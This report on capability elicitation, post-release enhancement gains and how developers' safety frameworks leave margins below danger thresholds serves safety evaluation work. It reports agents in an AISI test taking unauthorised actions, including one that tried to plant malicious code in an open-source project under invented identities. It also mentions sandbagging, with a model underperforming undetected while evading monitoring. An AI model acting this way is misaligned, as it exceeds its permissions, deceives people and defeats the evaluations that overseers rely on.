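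Fine-tuning also helped, although the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. After five passes through them, it did better on the test exercises however many attempts it was allowed. After ten passes, its solutions became less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. Redesigning the workflow also improved the success rate, but results varied a lot between versions. Both methods used most of the budget before the attack began, leaving enough for only about three attempts.

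Preparation matters more when an attacker gets only one chance. To test this case, the researchers counted only single attempts. The gains were much smaller, and adding rounds stopped helping at 40.

The study has other limits. The exercises are easy, and the researchers compared all five changes on only one model, which was already dated by 2026. Newer models may gain more because they make better use of long runs, or less because they already succeed at most such exercises. The test was also small, and the error bars account for chance differences between attempts but not for the choice of exercises. Part of the gain came from repeated attempts, because the baseline counted one attempt and the improved figure counted several. The $36 covers computing but not the skilled work of building the software.

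Any evaluator could also achieve a gain that takes so few resources, so the study is better evidence that many evaluations stop too early than that attackers have resources evaluators cannot match. None of the published evaluations that Wei and colleagues list included automatic revision of instructions, fine-tuning on the model's own successes or redesign of the workflow. At a minimum, they want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and rounds until performance stops improving, and to show that it has. That would cover two of the five changes.

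### Do testers need an advantage over users?

Failed attempts alone cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, and users will together search for it much longer than the evaluators did. Some critics therefore argue that a pre-release test can bound later misuse only if the evaluators have an advantage over users. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, went further in a February 2026 address to the Canadian House of Commons, saying of current tests, "They cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

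An advantage over attackers can help evaluators because they don't have to find the exact technique an attacker will later use. Fine-tuning on good examples may bring out an ability that users could also reach with a clever prompt. If the fine-tuned model still fails by a wide margin, a better prompt is less likely to overturn the inability claim. The evaluators' advantage gives much less protection against new information, such as a newly published method that a user can paste into the prompt.

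Evaluators cannot have better access to an open-weight model than attackers have. The developer may still have better training software, more computing power and more experts, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. But those advantages may shrink after release as tools improve and computing gets cheaper.

Greater access for evaluators also carries risks. AISI tested Mythos 5 and other agents with internet access and without the developer's cybersecurity safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls.

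The usual reply to the critics is that most attackers are less skilled than evaluators, so expert tests already overstate what a typical attacker could do, but this depends on the attacker. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker they have in mind by six attributes: technical skill, field knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. At least one company's framework already calls for evaluators to extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those of the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this approach 75% but asks for more detail on those resources.

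The reply works best for a novice working alone on a biological weapon. They have little money, cannot easily tell a good plan from a bad one and may not know how to phrase a useful question. Evaluators with expert help and a few weeks can probably get more from the model. The reply is weaker for a novice hacker with an open-weight model, because all five of Wei and colleagues' changes let the model improve its own results without expert knowledge of hacking. Someone else can also package these methods into a tool that takes no skill to use.

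Organised criminals may have less expertise than a developer's security team, but they have money, months to spare and a direct reward for success. If they can practise on a copy of the target's software, they can search for much longer than evaluators, who need some other advantage to compensate. If a single failure would alert the target, the criminals' extra computing power helps them less, and a careful test by skilled evaluators is more informative.

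The critics' argument applies best to states, which can employ specialists for years, collect secret data and wait for better techniques. A few weeks of testing cannot reproduce that effort, and evaluators may fall short even if they can fine-tune the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly report that attackers, including some with links to states, use their models in hacking operations. Zhang reports that, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

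## Estimating the size of the gains

Adding a single phrase to the prompt raised a model's score on arithmetic problems by 61 points, or by 45 compared with the best ordinary prompt. METR's scaffolds added 8 points to GPT-4's success rate on agent tasks, and a larger token budget extended the best models' time horizon for hacking from about 2 hours to about 14. These gains are hard to rank because a point on one test may be much harder to earn than a point on another. Researchers have tried to solve this by converting gains into a common unit, most often the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect.

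### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and an enhancement then raises its score. To get the same score from a plain model, the developer would have needed a larger amount of computation, C′. The compute-equivalent gain of the enhancement is

C′ / C.

Over part of their range, many benchmark scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If every tenfold increase in training adds b points, and the enhancement adds d points, then

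C′ / C = 10^(d/b).

On a test where b is 10, an enhancement worth 7 points has a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5. A model without the enhancement would need about five times as much training to score as well.

The result depends as much on b, the number of points that tenfold more training adds, as on the enhancement. On a test where b is only 2, the same 7-point improvement gives a gain of over 3,000. The figure is so large because extra training hardly helps on that test.

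### The 2023 survey

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides the estimates that most later work relies on. It sorts enhancements into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing several answers and picking one) and data (better material for fine-tuning). It reports no new experiments and takes its figures from the papers that introduced each technique. The table shows some of the main results, with one-time cost as a share of the original training computation and running cost as a multiple of the plain model's.

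| Technique | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 | Comparison across model families |
| A few solved examples | Prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 | Comparison within a family |
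| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10 | Comparison within a family |
| LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | Scaffolding | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 | Comparison, with estimated training computation |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Solution choice | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 | Comparison within a family |
| A verifier trained to check every step | Solution choice | About 8 on maths, on top of an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 | Fitted line |
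| Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | 1 | Comparison for 67, fitted line for 5 |

The comparisons work by finding a small enhanced model that beats a larger model without the enhancement. On GSM8K, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times as much computation, and Davidson and colleagues put the gain from chain of thought as equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation. In principle this method gives a minimum, since the small model might also have beaten an even larger one.

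Where no model with more training matched the improved model's score, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated. Checking every step raised the maths score by about 8 points, while a model with roughly 200 times as much training had scored 20 points higher. Assuming the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, checking every step was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training. For Minerva on hard maths problems, the same approach gave a gain of 1,700 times from fine-tuning, and 1.2 million times when the model also answered repeatedly and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high.

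Even an estimate meant as a minimum can be too high. PaLM's largest version had too little training for its size, which made it easy to outperform. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought with newer Anthropic models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Part of the drop came from using mostly less mathematical tests. On the eighth test, which covered algebra, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought, and the formula gave a gain of 0.05. Taken literally, this means chain of thought did as much harm as cutting the model's training by a factor of 20, yet it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

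The research organisation Epoch AI, which took part in the survey, summarised the findings as gains of 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the training cost (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave policymakers a single figure of about 5. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposed that regulators could use the same unit to allow for future enhancements, which is convenient where a law is already based on training computation.

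We can't tell from these figures how much more capability anyone could get from a model released today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023. Developers have since built many of them into their training. When a developer trains a model to reason and use tools before release, evaluators' measurements already include that gain, and users can't add it again.

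### Selection, baselines and running costs

People who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it did well. Davidson and colleagues add that inventors are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model that lacks the technique when it makes their technique look good. For each test, the survey also usually kept the highest gain that any pair of models supported. A gain of 5 to 20 is therefore probably too high for a task that wasn't chosen to show off a technique.

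Averaging over techniques would understate the danger, because an attacker tries many techniques on one task and keeps the best. The survey's problem is that it selected tests as well as techniques.

The plain model's score can be as uncertain as the gain. Lifland, Becker and Campos collected results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. Four papers reported scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87% for GPT-4 without a scaffold. GPT-3.5 with the LATS agent scored 86.9%. That is well above the lowest GPT-4 score and about equal to the highest, so the gain of "over 10" in the survey depends partly on which GPT-4 score one uses.

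Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the extra computation an enhancement uses when the model runs. Lifland and colleagues list a scaffolded GPT-4 that solved 85.1% of the HumanEval problems using about 32 times the usual computation. GPT-4 without the scaffold solved 84.1% at least once in 128 attempts. The second figure assumes that the user can recognise a correct program, while the scaffold had to choose one itself. Even so, much of the scaffold's gain may come from more computation rather than a better method. Leaving this out matters less for someone who needs one success than for a company serving millions of customers. Davidson and colleagues note that a single user's running costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

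Finally, the gain can change with the size of the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this on puzzles solved by finding a sequence of moves, using small models of ten sizes and 11 training budgets that spanned a factor of a thousand. Fine-tuning on solutions alone improved the one-attempt score at every scale. With 16 attempts, its advantage over the plain model shrank as the models grew. Fine-tuning that included written reasoning did better with 16 attempts, especially on harder puzzles. The gain measured on a small model could therefore be higher or lower than the gain on a large one, depending on the technique and the number of attempts.

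A controlled experiment would avoid many of these problems. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers trained a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with and without improvements to the training method, then compared how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Those improvements change the original training, so they can't be applied to a finished model, but researchers could test later enhancements on a family of models in much the same way.

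### How gains combine

If two enhancements each give a fivefold gain, using both might give a 25-fold gain, or still only a fivefold one if they correct the same mistakes. When scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the gain, multiplying the gains is the same as adding the points, so two improvements of 7 points would make 14. This can't continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.

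The survey contains some evidence of overlap. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of competitive programming problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three techniques added 1.1, 3.8 and 1.8 percentage points, and the other three slightly lowered the score. Adding them in a different order might have changed the individual contributions. With Minerva, choosing the most common of many answers raised the estimated gain on GSM8K only from 5 to 6, but raised it from 5 to 12 on a broader set of science and maths questions.

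Lifland and colleagues found one case in which the gains from two techniques seemed to multiply. On questions that require several searches, they estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for both together, slightly more than the product of the two. They were unsure whether they had interpreted the results correctly. Davidson and colleagues had treated the same 39-point difference as LATS's lead over ReAct. If that reading is right, the calculation doesn't show what LATS would add without ReAct.

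### The forecast of March 2024

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how much more capable a leaked or open-weight model would become as people invented new enhancements. They extended the survey's list of techniques and ordered it by date. Published gains came from favourable tests, so they used their judgement to lower many of them to fit an imagined "average task". For example, they lowered the gain from teaching a model to browse the web from about 20 on question answering to 8 overall.

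They then estimated how much each new technique added to older ones of the same type. Solved examples had a gain of 26 and chain of thought a gain of 3, but the two overlap, so they raised the 3 to the power of 0.5 before multiplying it by 26. This gave a total of 45 for prompting. By late 2023, their totals for the other categories were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

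To combine the categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

With M set to 0.6, the five totals combine to about 45,000. Simply multiplying them would give about 860 million. Nobody had measured M, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. The total gain had grown about fourfold a year with M at 0.3, about tenfold at 0.6, and about fortyfold at 0.8.

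Lifland and colleagues described this work as unfinished and heavily reliant on guesswork, and their main conclusion was that the data were inadequate. They had not held running costs constant, which made growth look too fast, but they had probably also missed many techniques, which would have the opposite effect. They also expected each further enhancement to the same model to help less. For example, they thought it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, however many enhancements people added.

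### What has happened since

If gains had continued to grow tenfold a year, then by March 2026 a model from March 2024 could have performed like a plain model with 100 times as much training. The best evidence for growth on this scale comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much reasoning training had added. The researchers fitted a curve relating training computation to scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several pairs of models and three science and maths tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably took less than 20% as much computation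 as the original training.

A tenfold gain within about a year of the forecast is roughly what the forecast implied. But we don't know for certain which models share a base. Epoch AI thought that o3 might have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, for instance. In Anthropic's models, only about half of the gain came from the new training, and the other half from letting the model think for longer. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken, showed practically no improvement. And most of the gain was never available to someone who only had access to GPT-4o.

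Estimates of the yearly gain from enhancements, meaning training and techniques added after a model's original training, remain poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found too little public data to establish a trend for them. Anthropic has estimated threefold a year, but called the figure informal and gave no reasoning. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all improvements in training methods and data combined, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Enhancements are only one part of that, so tenfold for enhancements alone looks high, though the range is too wide to rule it out.

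Some published rates are even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This rate is for newly trained models, which can have better data and a better design from the start, advantages that someone with an old model can't add later.

The strongest evidence against the forecast comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the best score that models reach for a given amount of original training. If enhancements were adding a factor of ten every year on most tasks, that score should have risen steeply over time. It kept rising in maths but was mostly stable elsewhere. A stable score could also mean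 that some tests had little room left to improve. Even so, a tenfold yearly gain seems believable for maths during the rise of reasoning models, but too fast as a general rate for what outsiders can add to a finished model.

None of these estimates follows one model over several years. Lifland and colleagues proposed an experiment that would come closer, in which researchers apply many combinations of enhancements to the same base models. Comparisons on a single model show that the gains can be large. Starace cites a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with limited elicitation and 62.2% with better elicitation. That gap shows how much the first test missed, but not how fast the best available methods were improving.

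### Which unit to use

Gains are easiest to measure in percentage points, because that only requires testing the same model twice. But these gains are hard to compare between different tests, and even within one test, a one-point gain doesn't always represent the same improvement. Going from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the failures, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth. Gundlach and colleagues therefore converted accuracy to a scale that gives more weight to changes near the top.

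A time horizon is easier to picture and has no upper limit, so it remains useful after models have solved nearly all of an older benchmark. Measuring one requires many tasks with known human completion times, and a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about laboratory work. The result also depends on elicitation. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study and less on the others, and it treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

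If a gain is expressed in months of model progress, policymakers can see how soon an ordinary new model would match an enhanced old one. The conversion depends on the pace of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that hardware and better training methods together multiply effective training computation by more than 10 a year. At that pace, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals at most about eight months of progress.

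How many months a capability gap represents depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on this index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 4,766 academic papers, found that the typical evaluation tested a model 10.85 points behind the best available at the time, partly because of publication delays and limited access to models. That gap represents almost nine months of progress at the later pace and about 16 months at the earlier one.

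Converting a cost saving into months of progress can also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues equate the hundredfold saving from their best scaffolds with about two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold a year. But a scaffold that makes a task a hundred times cheaper doesn't necessarily let the model do what models two years newer can do.

For a capability threshold, gains are best measured as changes in the success rate on the tasks that define the threshold, reported with the inference budget and number of attempts. Lifland and colleagues also recommend that future work focus on raw performance. Converting a compute-equivalent gain back into percentage points means multiplying its base-10 logarithm by b, the number of points that tenfold more training adds. In the hacking example, the model solved 22% of the exercises and the threshold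 was 40%. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 would add 7 points if b is 10, but 21 points if b is 30, which would make the inability claim false. Estimating b for a dangerous task requires several plain models from the same family, with known amounts of training, and outside evaluators seldom have them.

Some thresholds aren't defined by a score. Anthropic's CB-2, for example, compares a model's help with that of a world-leading specialist. Expressing a gain as extra training computation or months of progress can't show whether an enhanced model has reached that level, so experts would have to judge the model's work directly.

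## How safety cases and company frameworks allow for later gains

A developer that relies on an inability claim has to allow for later improvement in the model, even though nobody can predict with much confidence how far a released model will improve in the next year. The allowance is the margin between the ability measured in the developer's tests and the capability threshold. A developer can state this margin as a number, or try to get more capability out of the model than attackers will. It can also limit how long the claim lasts, or write down how the claim might fail and how it would respond. Most companies combine these approaches.

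### Four ways to leave room

A developer that uses a numerical margin treats a model as dangerous before its score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 40% of a set of hacking exercises and the margin is 18 points, only a model that scores below 22% passes. The developer has to know roughly how large later gains can be and measure them on the same scale as the threshold. The margin fails if a single enhancement adds more than expected, or if the developer raises the threshold as its models get close to it.

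A developer needs a smaller safety margin if it can elicit a model's abilities more strongly than attackers can, because its test results are then already a high estimate of what attackers will get. This approach works best against novices and worst against states, and it weakens as people invent methods that the evaluators did not have. It can also fail if evaluators overlook methods that already exist. The version history of Anthropic's risk framework (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of the company's tests had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting more than two years earlier, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that the omissions had hidden much ability.

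A developer can also limit its claim in time, saying only that the model will stay below the threshold until the next round of tests, perhaps six months away. This assumes that gains arrive slowly enough for the margin to last until then, and that the developer can act if the new tests go badly. The first assumption may fail if someone publishes a much better scaffold the week after a test. The second fails for open-weight models because the developer can retest the model but cannot withdraw the copies, so the claim has to hold for as long as anyone might use them.

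The developer can also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it, and pair each one with a mitigation. This shows reviewers where the case is weak. Its value depends on whether the developer has identified the defeaters that matter and actually carries out the mitigations.

### The elicitation branch of a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how defeaters work in a full inability argument about hacking. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims that are specific enough for evidence to support. One of these, close to the hacking example at the start, is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure. The evidence is again a low score on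 capture-the-flag exercises.

A low score supports a claim of inability only if the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities as fully as the risk in question requires. Goemans and colleagues therefore add a separate claim that there was no under-elicitation. They divide it into two claims, that the evaluators worked hard and well enough and that the model was not sandbagging. They also assume, without offering evidence, that inadequate work by evaluators and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation.

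The effort evaluators need to make depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should try prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. Even this standard covers only methods known at the time.

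Goemans and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that the elicitation was good enough:

- records of the process, with transcripts for independent reviewers, compliance with outside guidelines and audits of the developer's quality management
- monitoring of leaderboards and developer forums, to see which enhancements people are applying to similar released models
- results from fine-tuning the model on the task

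The records can show that the evaluators were careful, but even careful evaluators can miss a technique. Monitoring is the most directly relevant to later gains because it shows how much new methods have added to other models' capabilities.

The first defeater is that monitoring finds only what people disclose. A criminal group with a scaffold that doubles its success rate has good reason to keep it secret. The second is that attackers may have better data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. If the evaluators fine-tuned the model on worse examples, their result may be well below what the state could reach, as the experiments with password-locked models suggest.

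Fine-tuning should expose a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, unless its abilities have jumped suddenly. The developer can check for such a jump in the trend across a family of models. But fine-tuning can fail for other reasons, for example because the model would solve the task with a strategy that the evaluators did not think to demonstrate. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That is harder to maintain now that GPT-6 Astra has underperformed without being detected when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

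Goemans and colleagues propose the same remedy for both undisclosed improvements and private data, which is to set the capability threshold conservatively enough that a rise in real-world performance does not bring the model to a dangerous level. They don't say how conservative is enough. Answering these defeaters therefore depends on an unspecified numerical margin, which has to cover the gains that are hardest to estimate. A developer could roughly estimate the effect of private data by fine-tuning one copy of a model on public examples and another on better examples of its own. The difference in performance would suggest how much a well-supplied attacker might add, although a state could have even better data.

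Goemans and colleagues point out that their claims are all-or-nothing, while real developers will be more confident in some than in others. They suggest attaching a probability to each claim. If a developer is 90% confident in each of three claims, and the claims fail independently, it should be only 73% confident that all three are true. A weak assumption about elicitation would then lower the final figure. The template also has a branch for monitoring a released model and revising the case, which matters once the allowance has run out.

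### How large a margin a bigger budget requires

The inference budget is the easiest enhancement to plan for, because test results often follow a regular curve. In AISI's hypothetical case of 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, each doubling adds

(30 − 5) / log₂(50/2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points.

Suppose the evaluators stop at 50 million tokens, and the developer wants the claim to survive attackers who use 500 million. That is another 3.3 doublings, so the predicted score is

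30 + 5.4 × log₂(500/50) ≈ 48%.

The allowance for the larger budget is then 18 points. An evaluator who had stopped at 2 million tokens would have needed an allowance of 43 points to reach the same 48%, and would have had to guess the slope. Testing with more tokens lets the developer measure part of the gain that the allowance would otherwise have to cover.

The calculation assumes that the curve continues as before, but it might flatten. The table shows two alternatives, one in which each doubling after 50 million tokens adds half as much as the one before, and one in which the model stops improving.

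| Beyond 50 million tokens | 100 million | 200 million | 500 million | Allowance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain per doubling | 35% | 41% | 48% | 18 points |
| Gain halves with each doubling | 33% | 34% | 35% | 5 points |
| No further gain | 30% | 30% | 30% | None |

With a threshold of 40%, the inability claim fails at about 180 million tokens in the first case. In the second, it holds at any token budget because the remaining gains total less than 5.4 points. All three cases fit the results up to 50 million tokens equally well.

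Evidence from other models can help the developer choose between them. AISI reports that the newest models were still improving beyond 100 million tokens on its hacking tasks, and that no model completed its 32-step simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million. In an outside test that AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software. But AISI also warned in March that results from METR suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks. For hacking, a developer should plan on the first row unless it has measured a plateau. Medical questions are closer to the third row.

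In the hacking example at the start, the evaluators' best result was also 18 points below the threshold. If that result came from a run with 50 million tokens and the curve had the same slope, a tenfold larger budget would close nearly the whole gap. A scaffold that added 8 points, as METR's apparently did for GPT-4, would then make the claim false. To cover both gains, the developer would have to accept only models that score below about 14%, assuming the gains add up. The combined gain might be smaller if they overlap, or larger if a better scaffold helps the model use the extra tokens better.

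### How Anthropic's buffer changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), its framework for handling catastrophic risks, set a safety margin of a factor of six in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as extra training computation. Its tests were supposed to give a warning before a model came within that margin of the dangerous level. Anthropic would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

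The sixfold buffer was mainly meant to stop a training run from overshooting. A model that barely passed one round of tests could grow by a factor of four before the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for anything else. Once Anthropic had finished training a model and released it, the whole buffer was available for later enhancements, and Anthropic expected it to help with these too. It thought that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because elicitation techniques were developing quickly.

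Anthropic's buffer had to cover only enhancements that the company missed or that people invented later, because its definition of a dangerous model already accounted for known ones. Anthropic defined a model as dangerous if it could do certain things immediately, or after further work with the best techniques the company knew of, at less than 1% of the training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million of fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. A single new technique with a fivefold gain, the low end of the typical range in Davidson and colleagues' survey, would have used up most of the buffer.

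To apply the buffer, Anthropic had to know how many points a sixfold increase in training would add on each test. The answer could be about 8 points or 23, depending on whether a tenfold increase adds 10 or 30. Nobody had measured this for most of the dangerous tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one confidently. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

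At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and found that the extra time produced better elicitation. The change may have improved each measurement, but it also doubled the time for new techniques to accumulate between tests.

By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a qualitative judgement had replaced the factor of six. A model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic still retested after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of new elicitation methods. It used calendar time for the methods because it had no better way to measure their effect.

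The new wording addressed post-release gains more directly than the old number did, but it also excluded some of the worst cases. Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information, which excludes a state with a private database of vulnerabilities. The word "surprising" is also a problem, because a developer can call almost any advance that invalidates its claim a surprise unless it has written down beforehand what it expects. Anthropic did commit to forecasting how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests, but the forecasts were informal, and it hoped to make them reliable enough for risk decisions later.

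In a footnote, Anthropic said it left headroom in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning service or stole it in the months after testing. It gave no figure for the headroom and called these effects very difficult to estimate.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has no numerical buffer in its main text. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For weapons, the argument has to cover stolen models, and for novel weapons it will probably have to cover modified models too. Anthropic avoids specifics because it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

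| Version | Room below the threshold | When Anthropic reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A factor of six in effective compute | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "Sufficiently below", with headroom of unstated size | After a fourfold increase, or six months of new elicitation methods |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No number; a "strong argument" | A Risk Report every three to six months |

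The strong argument is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow it alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version is stricter in one respect, because each Risk Report must cover every model Anthropic has publicly deployed. At least twice a year, Anthropic therefore has to review any claim that an old model lacks a dangerous capability, even if no one has noticed a gain.

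Anthropic also revised its higher threshold for weapons in May 2026. In 2025, the threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. It now concerns whether a model can replace scarce world-leading specialists. The new version may describe the danger better, but nobody can say whether the margin below the threshold has grown or shrunk since 2025, because the two versions measure different things.

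### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, defines the High and Critical levels that OpenAI uses for its models. OpenAI still relied on inability when it published this version, writing that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that this would soon change.

According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. That is the right way to read a test result, but it doesn't tell a decision-maker how much more capable the model might be. If OpenAI suspects that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, it goes further and will either find a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do when trying.

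In August 2026 OpenAI avoided the need for a margin by giving up the claim of inability. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous ability makes no inability claim at that level for later gains to overturn. The evidence about Astra, along with a security incident involving Hugging Face, also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and place an open-ended hold on its largest planned run, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also promised to revise the framework, because the models it expected needed a broader approach.

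Google DeepMind started from a design much like Anthropic's. In its May 2024 framework, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with early-warning tests that would leave a safety buffer. In Meta's February 2025 framework, the most serious threshold instead depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

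If a rival releases a model that gives the same dangerous help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario, so it has more room below the threshold. OpenAI avoids this in biology by using a fixed baseline, comparing a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests a similar comparison for novel weapons, against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

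Few frameworks do well on these points. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewers from SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could emerge unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

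The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would still have scored only 39% in this area, less than in any other part of the assessment. At least one company earned 75% for describing strong elicitation, but none reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance, or how much risk it accepts.

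The grades measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. If a company publishes no record of changes, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat. Anthropic's decision to abandon its buffer is easier to judge because the company published both the number and its reasons for abandoning it.

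### METR's six-month forecast

METR allowed for later gains more explicitly when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It asked whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes).

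To project this forward, METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a plausible value for the current horizon and for the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. METR also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally for some time before the release, in which case the projected growth would start earlier. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the central estimate for the existing model. METR thought that most reasonable extrapolations would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger.

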